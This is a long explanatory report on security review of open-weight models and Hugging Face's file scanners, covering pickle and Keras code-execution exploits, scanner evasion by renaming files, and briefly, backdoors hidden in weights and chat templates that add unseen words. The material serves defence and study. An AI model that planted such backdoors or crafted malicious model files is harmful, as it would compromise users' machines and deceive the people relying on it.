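# Security auditing of popular open-weight models and the components they share

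## What an open-weight model is made of and what a security review covers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Running the model also requires a description of its structure, a way to turn text into numbers, and software to do the arithmetic. Most people get the files from a model hub, a website that hosts model repositories, each of which is the set of files under one model's name. The software comes from a fairly small group of free libraries that many other models also depend on.

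A security review looks for ways that a model, its files or the software that reads them could harm the user. A file may run malicious code when it is opened. The library that reads the file may have a bug. The model itself may behave badly even if the files and software are sound. These faults take different methods to find, so a model that has passed one kind of review may never have had another.

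The largest hub is Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there, and Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive put the number at more than 3 million when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the hub (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or by more than 2,000 a day. People cannot read files at that pace, so any check of the whole hub has to be automatic.

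### From the publisher to the user's machine

A publisher starts by uploading files to a repository. A small example is *custom-model*, by the user charlesxsh. In April 2025 it had seven files, five of which matter for security: `model.safetensors`, `config.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, and two Python files, `custom_model.py` and `custom_tokenizer.py`. A large language model's repository has much the same parts, but its weights fill many gigabytes, compared with 66.2 kilobytes here.

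`model.safetensors` holds the weights. The configuration file, `config.json`, lists the number of layers, the vocabulary size and other settings that a library uses to build the model's structure. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and uses a table to convert each piece to a number, because the model computes only with numbers. Anyone who alters that table changes the model's input without touching the weights. Models made for conversation usually also have a chat template, a small program that joins the turns of a conversation into one text and marks who is speaking. Whoever writes the template can add words to every conversation, and the user normally won't see them.

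The two Python files are known as remote code, which a repository includes when the Transformers library does not already support the model's structure. The library, which Hugging Face maintains, runs this code only if the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code`. According to the guide *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), setting the option downloads Python from the repository and executes it with the same access as the user's account.

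The risk at upload depends mostly on who is uploading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on an attacker who puts a malicious model on a trusted platform and passes it off as a legitimate one. The same attacker can also email the file, so that it never passes through a hub. Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file at each commit, or recorded change to the repository (Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*). All seven files in charlesxsh's repository, including the Python files, are labeled "Safe", which means that the hub's scanners found nothing.

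Next, the user downloads the model. In Transformers, one function, `from_pretrained`, takes the repository's name, fetches the weights and configuration, and loads them. Since a repository can change after someone has looked at it, Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises users of custom code to request a specific commit. This guarantees that they get the same files as before, but not that those files are safe.

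Most known attacks on model files take effect when the model is loaded. The library reads the configuration, builds the model's structure with random weights, and then replaces them with the downloaded ones. If the downloaded weights are in a format that can hold instructions, those instructions run during loading, as does any remote code.

Some people then run the model inside Transformers. Others use a separate runtime, a program built to run models efficiently, such as vLLM on servers or llama.cpp on personal computers. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, most such runtimes support a fixed list of model structures, with their own loader for each, and can run a model from just its configuration, safetensors weights and tokenizer. A runtime that works this way avoids the danger of running the repository's Python files, but its loaders add another danger because they parse files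 from strangers. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages in which a malformed file can corrupt the program's memory if the programmer has missed a check.

The last step is the application, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that opens files and sends messages. The concern here is how the model behaves. It may comply with requests it should refuse, or it may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The damage depends largely on what the application allows the model to do. A backdoor is a nuisance in a model that only sorts holiday photographs, but it could be very serious in an agent with access to a company's email.

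### Formats that hold data and formats that hold instructions

Three weight formats come up again and again.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call functions, so loading the file can run code chosen by its author. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for model weights in PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks.

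Safetensors is Hugging Face's replacement for pickle. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no executable code. Transformers loads the safetensors weights when a repository includes them.

The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF in August 2023 for running models locally. A single GGUF file holds the weights, often at reduced precision to save memory, together with the tokenizer, the settings and usually the chat template. The weights are plain data, but the template is a program that the runtime needs only when it has a conversation to format. This may be why JFrog (2025), a software-security company, places the risk of code execution at loading for pickle files but at prediction, when the model is answering, for GGUF files.

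Digregorio and colleagues show that model formats other than pickle can also be dangerous. They separate code-based formats, which store program objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model in a neutral notation such as JSON. Keras, another machine-learning framework, uses a data-based format. A `.keras` file is an archive that contains a JSON description of the model's layers. The researchers wrote a description in which one "layer" was `subprocess.run`, the Python function that starts other programs. While loading the model, Keras looked up the name, found that it referred to a function, and called it. The file contained no code in the ordinary sense, only the name of code that was already on the user's machine. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" in a private exchange about one of these reports.

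The safety of a format depends largely on what its loader will build from a file, so an instruction format with a strict loader may well be safer than a data format with a lax one. For example, PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which reads pickle files but rebuilds only blocks of numbers and simple values. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, gets much of its safety from a similar restriction, since its models can use only a limited set of predefined operations. But ONNX cannot express every model, and if a file contains only weights, the user has to get the code for the model's structure from somewhere else, which may be no more trustworthy than a file that included the code.

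### Five kinds of review

| Kind of review | What the reviewer examines | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scanning | The stored files, without loading them | Whether a file matches a known pattern of danger | New techniques, formats the scanner cannot read, the model's behaviour |
| Inspection of configuration and code | Settings, chat template, Python files | What these parts will make the software do | Bugs in the software itself, anything hidden in the weights |
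| Auditing of shared libraries | The source code of loaders, formats and runtimes | Whether a crafted file could subvert the software | Whether a particular file tries to, and what later versions of the code introduce |
| Testing of the weights' behaviour | The model's responses to chosen inputs | How the model responds to those inputs | All the inputs that nobody tried |
| Checking of origin | Publisher, signatures, change history, parent model | Who released the files and whether they have changed since | Whether the publisher was careful, or honest |

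File scanning takes by far the least effort of the five, and is the only one that anybody performs on millions of models, but it can miss dangerous files made of ordinary parts. JFrog describes one such model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, which the hub's scanners had marked as safe. Its file called a function from the Transformers library that downloaded and loaded a second model, `zpbrent/reuse`, which JFrog classes as malicious. A scanner that checks function names against a list of suspects had little reason to flag the call, but a person who checked what it would download would have found the problem quickly.

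Auditing a library helps far more users per hour of work, since one bug can expose everyone who uses the library. Digregorio and colleagues manually reviewed the source code of Keras and Skops (a library for saving and sharing scikit-learn models) and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted file run code. Nobody had registered a vulnerability against the `.keras` format before. Scanning model files would not have found these vulnerabilities, because they were in the code that reads the files.

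Hugging Face reports that safetensors has also had an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, in a joint initiative with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI. The audit is good evidence about the code that reads and writes the format, but it provides no evidence about the weights in any particular file. A model with a backdoor in its weights can be stored in a valid safetensors file, with a harmless configuration and no remote code. Only a test of the model's behaviour might expose the backdoor, and the chance may be slim if the tester does not know the trigger.

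When people cannot check a model's contents, they fall back on checking its origin. For pickle files, Hugging Face advises loading models from trusted publishers and relying on signed commits, which tie a change to the holder of a cryptographic key. But many models on the hub are derivatives, meaning fine-tuned, merged, converted or compressed versions of someone else's model. Laufer and colleagues found that one IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations, and that independent developers had made many of them. A signature on a derivative identifies whoever made it, so trusting IBM is not enough reason to trust the derivative.

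### Flagged, vulnerable, malicious

Reports on the security of open-weight models give large numbers, and the numbers often describe different things.

A flagged model is one that a scanner has warned about. JFrog gives the example of a harmless file named `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl` ("FP" stands for false positive). Scanners on Hugging Face marked it unsafe because it contains `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers use `getattr` to reach dangerous functions, but here it fetches the ordinary `forward` step of an image-recognition model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* states that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

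A vulnerable component is software with an exploitable fault. Keras before version 3.9 is an example, because of the `subprocess.run` trick. The fault is listed as CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the Keras developers addressed it by limiting imports to a list of trusted modules. A component can be vulnerable without anyone having intended harm, and an old copy of Keras does no damage until it loads a file written to exploit the fault.

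A malicious file is one that somebody made to do harm, such as `zpbrent/reuse`, according to JFrog. This label is the hardest to apply because it depends on intent. JFrog also describes the model `MustEr/vgg16_light` as having clear malicious intent, though its hidden command only opens the Windows calculator. Security researchers commonly open the calculator to prove that a command ran, so one could just as well call that file a demonstration.

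A dangerous file may also go unflagged. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two files that exploited the Skops vulnerabilities they had found, several weeks after the details became public. Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

This is why the published counts can't be compared directly. Protect AI, a security company, began scanning the hub in October 2024 under the partnership that its *4M Models Scanned* describes. By April 2025, according to figures quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, it had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per flagged model, so the total depends on whether one counts issues or models. It also depends on the scanner's rules. Digregorio and colleagues also cite earlier monitoring of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models in three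 months. That monitoring searched for techniques already known at the time, so its count is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Because the two figures come from different periods and different search methods, dividing 91 by 51,700 would not give the share of flagged models that are malicious.

JFrog examined the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe on Hugging Face and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. The figure may be roughly right, but JFrog published it while launching a competing scanner, and it covers only pickle warnings, so nobody can apply it to Protect AI's total. Counts of vulnerabilities are even less useful for estimating how many bad files are on the hub. The six in Keras and Skops are software faults, and the number of people each one exposes depends on how many still run the old versions and load files from strangers.

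## What model hubs scan automatically

The flags behind these counts come from scanners on one hub, Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs some of them, and security companies supply others, whose results appear on the hub's pages. Up to six scanners may check a newly uploaded file, but they cover different files and look for different things.

### The hub's own scans

At each commit, Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program that looks for the signatures of known malware. The scan can take a few minutes, during which the file has no badge. According to Hugging Face, a file also has no badge if its scan ended in an error, so a user can learn very little from a missing badge.

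Hugging Face and Cisco give conflicting accounts of how well ClamAV covers model files. Hugging Face says in its guide to pickle scanning that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. But Cisco, whose Talos group develops ClamAV, has announced an update that detects dangerous code in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. Cisco also said it would provide scanning for every public file uploaded to the hub. Its account is probably more current, because the Hugging Face guide still describes safetensors as a format the company is experimenting with.

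Hugging Face runs a separate scan on pickle files to look for suspicious imports. A pickle file cannot define new functions, so it can only call ones that it imports from the user's machine, with arguments chosen by the file's author. An attacker can get around this by storing a malicious program as text and importing `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code, but `exec` must still appear among the file's imports. The scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them, lists every import next to the file, and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and tells users that they are still responsible for checking files.

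Hugging Face also scans for leaked credentials, mostly for the publisher's benefit. A program called TruffleHog searches every new or modified file for passwords, access tokens and keys, as Hugging Face explained when it added the scan. TruffleHog then tests each one with the service that issued it. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the publisher gets an email only if the credential works, and can opt out of these emails. A credential that fails the test may still be valid, since a network error can also make the test fail.

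Emailing a publisher about an exposed credential does not cancel the credential. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of the hub's public datasets. The count covers datasets, not models, and it may overstate how careless the publishers were, because some of the credentials could come from other people's web pages that a publisher had collected as training data. In that case, the publisher who receives the email cannot cancel them.

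### The outside scanners

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks the files of public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face. By April 2025 Protect AI had extended it to several more formats, including Joblib, which is based on pickle, and llamafile, which packages a model with the program that runs it. Guardian also unpacks nested archives, because attackers use compression to hide code. Some of its rules come from huntr, Protect AI's bug-bounty programme, which had received more than 200 reports about model files by April 2025.

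Protect AI treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code does, reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for a bank that does not want to load any unknown code. But it means that Protect AI's totals do not separate deliberately malicious files from files that merely could do harm.

As of 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI does not specify whether "model" here means a repository or a version, so it had flagged either about 3.7% of repositories or about 1.2% of versions. The company also answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in the preceding 30 days, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. No scanner could read a file of many gigabytes that quickly, so most of these requests were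 presumably look-ups of stored results.

These appear to be Protect AI's latest published totals. By August 2026, the hub had about 2.96 million public model repositories, more than twice as many as these totals cover. A later study took 16,977 flagged models from the company's database in January 2026, only about a third of 51,700. The difference is unexplained. The study may have selected certain formats or kinds of warning, and publishers may have deleted some flagged models, but these are guesses.

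JFrog's scanner arrived in March 2025 with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark for models that developers can regard as safer, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the scanner first looks for models that execute code during loading, and a verification system then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. Hugging Face says the goal is to reduce false positives. JFrog may therefore clear a file that Protect AI flags, even if each company is correct by its own standard.

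JFrog offered scanning for all models hosted on Hugging Face when it launched the integration. Its documentation lists nine model types, including PyTorch, pickle, TensorFlow's SavedModel and GGUF. The list omits Safetensors, which makes sense because that format holds no code. It also omits Skops, despite the vulnerabilities in its loader.

The newest of the outside services is VirusTotal, which collects verdicts on files from many antivirus programs. Hugging Face announced its use of the service in October 2025 (XciD and pcuenca, 2025, *add virus total colab blog post*), promising continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. For this check, the hub only compares a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, the hub displays the earlier result. The contents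 never leave the hub, which protects privacy. But changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so the comparison will find nothing on a file that an attacker has just written.

VirusTotal (2025) announced at the same time that it was adding tools made for model files, including picklescan and ModelScan. These may improve its records, but only for files that reach VirusTotal by some other route. In July 2026, the security section of Hugging Face's documentation had pages on malware, pickle and secrets scanning, Protect AI and JFrog, but none on VirusTotal, so it is unclear whether a VirusTotal detection changes a file's overall label.

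### What the labels mean and whether they stop a download

Hugging Face combines the scanners' results into one label for each file. Digregorio and colleagues found that it uses the most severe result, so a file that one scanner rates "Unsafe" gets that label even if every other scanner found no issue.

Pickle files can also receive a middle label, "caution", which is common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested they were pickle files. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". The other 1,266 had no valid result, although 685 of them were pickle files.

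Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning covers safe and unsafe imports but does not define "caution". Some of the warnings appear in *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, a page by the security company Mend.io, which checks flagged models by hand. One warning is about imports that "may be unsafe", and a milder one is about imports that "require your attention". The wording does not reliably indicate how dangerous a file is. Mend.io confirmed that a file in `mkiani/gpt2-runpy` with the milder warning was unsafe because it opens a browser, and cleared a file in `Bingsu/adetailer` with the stronger warning.

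Users can apparently still download a flagged file. Hugging Face's page on malware scanning describes a warning to users and a recommendation that the owner remove the file, but no block on downloads. The most popular "unsafe" file in Qin and colleagues' sample came from the publisher boltzgen and had about 0.6 million monthly downloads. Allowing these downloads isn't necessarily a failure, because Qin and colleagues counted files labeled "unsafe" as benign in their own tests, and a block would have kept many people from using a harmless model.

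Protect AI offers automatic blocking to paying Guardian customers, and Cisco lets customers of its Secure Access product block models that may contain threats. Everyone else has to notice the label, which is harder for people who never open the web page. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloaded models from the command line asked how to see the results before downloading. The reply pointed to an optional setting that requests them from the hub, 50 files at a time instead of the usual 1,000.

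Publishers can also have trouble disputing a label they think is wrong. In the thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher was fairly sure that the hub had wrongly flagged some of its repositories, including a model that classifies the severity of vulnerabilities. The person who replied did not know of any set procedure and suggested the general contact address in the pickle guide.

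### Other hubs

Digregorio and colleagues also read the documentation of four other hubs and found no scanning of uploaded models in any of them.

For protection, Kaggle Models relies mainly on its notebooks, which run in Kaggle's cloud, isolated from the user's computer. A malicious model that runs there should not be able to reach the user's files, but this isolation ends once the user downloads the model. TensorFlow Hub has been part of Kaggle since 2023. Its default format is SavedModel, which TensorFlow's developers describe as insecure for untrusted models.

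Keras Hub distributes models in the `.keras` format and leaves security to the Keras library, so it depends on the same loading checks that accepted `subprocess.run` as a layer before Keras 3.9.

PyTorch Hub is a command that downloads a repository from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and runs the Python code there that loads the model. It stores no models itself. PyTorch's developers maintain an official list of models and accept submissions to it, but the command also works with any other public repository. A user who points it to one is running a stranger's program, and PyTorch Hub does not scan the code or check its integrity first.

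The comparison dates from 2025, and some of these hubs may have added scanning since. It also relies mostly on documentation, so it could miss scanning that a hub doesn't disclose. JFrog's documentation gives a little more evidence, since it lists Hugging Face as the only public hub whose models its scanner covers.

### A test with known exploits

The two Skops files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" were part of a larger test. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one undisguised exploit for each of their six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops. Each exploit opened a command shell, from which an attacker could run further commands. For comparison, they uploaded five more Keras models, some with a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code. HDF5 in the table below is an older Keras format.

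| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit with `subprocess.run` as a layer (`.keras`) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit that reuses Keras's own functions (`.keras`) | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras exploit with a harmful Lambda layer (HDF5) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits (`.skops`) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
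| Skops exploit consisting of a pickle file named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two models with a harmless Lambda layer (HDF5 and `.keras`) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Model with a harmful Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two models with no Lambda layer (HDF5 and `.keras`) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub's own scanners flagged none of the eleven files. ClamAV reported no issues, though it is unclear whether the test came before or after Cisco's update. The pickle scanner marked all eleven as "not a pickle", although one of them was. It relied on the file's name, which the attacker chooses. When the researchers uploaded the pickle again under other names, the scanner recognised it with endings such as `.pkl`, `.pt` and `.h5`, but not with `.skops`, `.keras` or `.json`.

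Protect AI caught the `subprocess.run` exploit with a rule about non-Keras layers. The researchers were not very surprised, because Hugging Face had announced new Protect AI rules after the vulnerability became public and had cited it as an example. Protect AI says that Guardian was already warning users about affected models before the public disclosure. The test took place after the disclosure, so it cannot show whether this is true.

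The scanners did worse on Lambda layers. Protect AI marked both harmless ones as suspicious and found no issue with the harmful one in the `.keras` file. JFrog marked all of them as unsafe, and its reports on the harmless ones mentioned malicious code that was not there. JFrog's scanner is supposed to analyse the code it finds, but here it may have flagged every layer, including the harmful ones, only because it was a Lambda layer.

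Three of the six exploits were labeled "Unsafe", two were labeled "Safe", and one got no label, even after the researchers uploaded it again. Using several scanners helped, since Protect AI and JFrog each caught an exploit that the other missed, but it also led to two harmless models being labeled "Unsafe".

Six exploits are far too few to estimate how often the scanners miss an attack, and they target only two libraries. Still, the test should have been easy, because the attacks were public and nobody had tried to hide them. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a separate test in which the firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub and the scanners did not detect it.

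### What a "safe" label can mean

The label "Safe" covers both files that the scanners have read and files, like the two Skops exploits, in formats that none of them supports. For the exploits, JFrog returned "not a model", which might have made a careful user wonder, while Protect AI reported "No issue". The final label did not show this difference. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a neutral label for incompatible files would have been more informative. This change would be easy to make and would remove the most misleading case.

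Hugging Face tells owners that a flagged repository will appear as safe again once they remove the suspicious file. But the hub keeps each repository's history, so a user who requests an older commit may still get the file unless the owner also removes it from the history. Users who follow the advice to pin a specific commit may therefore download different files from the ones the current label describes.

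Many users probably take more comfort from the scanners than this justifies. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. The researchers call their small sample indicative rather than representative. The extra comfort has some basis for most pickle files, since at least one scanner has usually read the file.

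## How file scanners judge a model file, and how often they are right

A scanner that has read every byte of a pickle file still has to decide whether the instructions in it are dangerous. Almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, as Kellas, Li and colleagues report in *PickleBall* (2025), so most scanners, and most tests of them, focus on that format.

### The pickle machine

Python loads a pickle file with a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which carries out the file's instructions in order. The machine keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, and instructions can add objects to the top or remove them from it. When the machine reaches the `STOP` instruction, it returns the top object, which the program that loaded the file treats as the model.

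Most instructions only put plain values on the stack or arrange them. Qin and colleagues sort the ones that matter for security into imports, invocations and alterations. An import such as `GLOBAL` fetches a function or class from the user's machine, using a name read from the file. An invocation such as `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. An alteration such as `SETITEM` changes an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a table.

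Python offers these instructions because many objects are hard to store as plain values. A programmer can give a class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when it saves an object of that class, and the pickle machine calls the function when it loads the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class for blocks of weights whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads the numbers from disk.

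The machine does not check whether the function is related to models, so an attacker can name `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and supply a command as the argument. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

### One harmless file

YOLO11, a model from the company Ultralytics that finds objects in images, is a useful example because it is harmless and several scanners flag it anyway. In simplified form, a file of this kind makes the pickle machine do the following:

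1. Import `OrderedDict`, a standard Python container, and call it to create an empty one.
2. Put the name of a layer on the stack.
3. Import `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, a PyTorch function, and call it with the location and shape of the layer's numbers, which produces a block of weights.
4. Store the block in the container under the layer's name, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other layers.
5. Import `getattr` and call it to fetch the `forward` method of the part that detects objects.
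6. Stop, and return the finished model.

A scanner first has to find these instructions, since PyTorch packs them into a ZIP archive with the numbers, and other libraries package them differently. It then lists the imports. `OrderedDict` and `_rebuild_tensor_v2` are both on PyTorch's own list of safe names. `getattr` is not, because it can fetch nearly any part of any object. Whether the file is flagged depends on the scanner's design.

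### Forbidden names and permitted names

The simplest design checks a file against a list of forbidden names. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, works mainly this way. Its list includes `getattr`, so it flags YOLO11. Such a list is quick to check and easy to explain, but it misses any dangerous function that nobody has thought to add.

A scanner that uses a list of permitted names has the opposite weakness, flagging harmless files. In the configuration that Qin and colleagues tested, Fickling, from Trail of Bits, permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. Real models need functions from PyTorch and other libraries, so in one of the tests Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it could read. It would have flagged YOLO11 even without `getattr`.

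PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its own pickle scan, combines the two lists and also warns about names on neither. Qin and colleagues ran it on 706 real files from popular repositories. It flagged 177 of them (25.1%), but the researchers found nothing malicious in any of the 706 when they inspected the instructions by hand.

These 706 files were the 685 pickle files without a valid scan result on the hub and the 21 that the hub had labelled "unsafe", so they were not a random sample. Leaving out the 21 changes little, since PickleScan still flagged 22.8% of the others that it could read. The hub had labelled about a third of the popular pickle files it scanned "caution" or "unsafe", which doesn't suggest that 22.8% is unusually high.

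All three scanners judge a call mostly by the function's name, which is often not enough to tell whether the call is harmful. In `knalin55/CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA`, another harmless model that all three flagged, `getattr` only looks up fixed training settings. But attackers do use `getattr`, so removing it from a forbidden list would also be a mistake.

Researchers have repeatedly evaded scanners. One response is to lengthen the lists, which tends to produce more false warnings. *SafePickle* (2026) instead uses a machine-learning detector for pickle files, which learns from examples. The other designs look at what a function is used for or what happens when the file loads.

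### Judging a function by its use

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a function after the file has imported it. DITTO starts the normal loading function of the user's framework, such as `torch.load`, and takes over just before the framework passes the instructions to the pickle machine, so it reads exactly the instructions the framework would have executed, however the file is packaged.

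DITTO then imitates the pickle machine. It runs routine instructions, but when it reaches a risky import, call or alteration, it only records what would have happened and which earlier results the step depended on. It uses PyTorch's list of safe names to decide which steps to record. It then cuts the record down to the risky steps and everything that led to them. For one malicious file that called `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two: the import of `eval` and the call to it with the attacker's text.

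DITTO instructs a large language model to make the final judgment on the basis that a harmless file should only load a model's structure and weights. The language model describes how the file uses each risky function and rates the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious". It rated the YOLO11 file "likely benign" because it found that `getattr` fetches the `forward` method and that nothing afterwards accesses the network or starts a program.

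When the language model received the full record instead of the extracted steps, false positives rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO failed to finish on eight files. With extraction, DITTO produced 20 false positives over three runs. In 7 of them, the language model correctly explained why the file was harmless but then rated it malicious. In the other 13, the extracted steps did not contain enough evidence to be sure.

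DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses, so users need to know which one produced a verdict. Three models were tested on the same files. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed no malicious files. GPT-4.1-nano raised only 3 false alarms but missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that print a message and do no damage. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes, though a single set of test files can't show that it never would.

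### Loading only what a model needs

A restricted loader blocks calls to any function that is not on its permitted list, rather than classifying the file. An attack may therefore fail even if nobody has recognised the file as malicious, but users also can't load a harmless model that needs an unlisted function.

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is the most common restricted loader, and has been on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the mode does not permit. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries switch the protection off to avoid this problem. Flair, a text-processing library, does so because its models would not load otherwise, and many of its users probably never find out.

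PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate permitted list for each kind of model. It derives the list from the source code of the library that produced the model, before seeing the model file. It starts with the model's main class. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of the arguments. Otherwise it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It repeats this for each new type until none are left. The result is two lists, one of names that a file may import and a shorter one of functions that it may call.

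Python does not require programmers to declare types, so this analysis can miss a name that a harmless model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces an unlisted import with a dummy object and continues to load. It stops only if something later tries to use the dummy.

In the researchers' own test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Of these, 36 were YOLO models, some of which need `getattr`. One in five is a high failure rate for a tool meant to replace the normal loader without anyone noticing, though `weights_only` does worse. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both loaders on nearly the same files, in which PickleBall rejected 52 of 254 harmless models and `weights_only` rejected 96. It notes that this comparison is a little unfair to PyTorch,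 which designed the mode to load weights, not complete models.

PickleBall also requires the user to know which library a model belongs to, and the researchers had to make small edits to some libraries before the analysis would work. A model that loads under PickleBall may still be unsafe, because the loader does nothing about backdoors in the weights and cannot guarantee that nobody will find a harmful use for the functions it permits.

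### Watching a file load

The remaining design loads the file in an isolated environment and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. This works for any format the environment can load, so it could also catch Keras exploits that contain no code.

A model's system calls are hard to judge because machine-learning frameworks make thousands of their own. One early tool looked for a few suspicious calls, such as those that open a network connection. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that 84% of the models the tool flagged were false positives. A framework may well open a connection for reasons unrelated to the model.

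Digregorio and colleagues built a system, MOAT, that compares each action with a list of what the framework normally does at that stage. To make the lists, they ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked every new kind of action by hand. The lists are short, with between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of framework and stage. This supports the researchers' main idea that models behave much more alike than ordinary programs do. Two PyTorch models, for example, load in almost the same way.

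ModelShield, by Ali and Case, looks for harmful behaviour instead. Most of its 195 patterns are sequences of actions. One pattern matches only if the process opens a credentials file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. ModelShield also tracks which calls the model caused, even when they come from another process that the model started.

MOAT and ModelShield therefore both list actions rather than names. MOAT lists permitted actions, so it needs an update whenever a framework starts doing something new. ModelShield needs a pattern for each kind of harm because it lists forbidden actions.

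Observation works only if the file runs. MOAT excluded 10,815 of the 88,789 files it collected from Hugging Face, mainly because the models needed software that was not installed. A file made to attack Windows may do nothing on the Linux machines that both systems use. MOAT also has no defence against a file that detects the analysis and does nothing malicious until the analysis ends, though its researchers know of no model file that has done this.

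ModelShield is also slower, with a median time of 12.3 seconds per model. In the test by Qin and colleagues, DITTO took 4.2 seconds on average and the name-based scanners about 0.2 seconds. The machines were different, so these times are only roughly comparable.

### What the scores measure

Tests of scanners count four outcomes. A true positive is a malicious file that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a malicious file that it clears. A false positive is a harmless file that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless file that it clears. The usual scores follow from these counts:

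- Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the scanner flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).

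Any of these can leave out files on which the scanner reaches no verdict. The decision rate, which is the share of files that get a definite verdict, accounts for them. *Beyond F1*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows how much difference it can make (Lan, Pandurangan et al., 2026).

The researchers, who work at eBay, tested three open-source scanners made by others: ModelScan, Fickling, and Promptfoo's ModelAudit. They generated 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of a file would not count as separate evidence. Of these, 70 were malicious and 65 were harmless. The other 10 contained deliberately broken files with no correct answer, which left 135 for scoring.

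| Scanner | Malicious families (70): flagged / cleared / no verdict | Harmless families (65): flagged / cleared / no verdict | Decision rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 / 0 / 48 | 0 / 45 / 20 | 49.6% | 100% |
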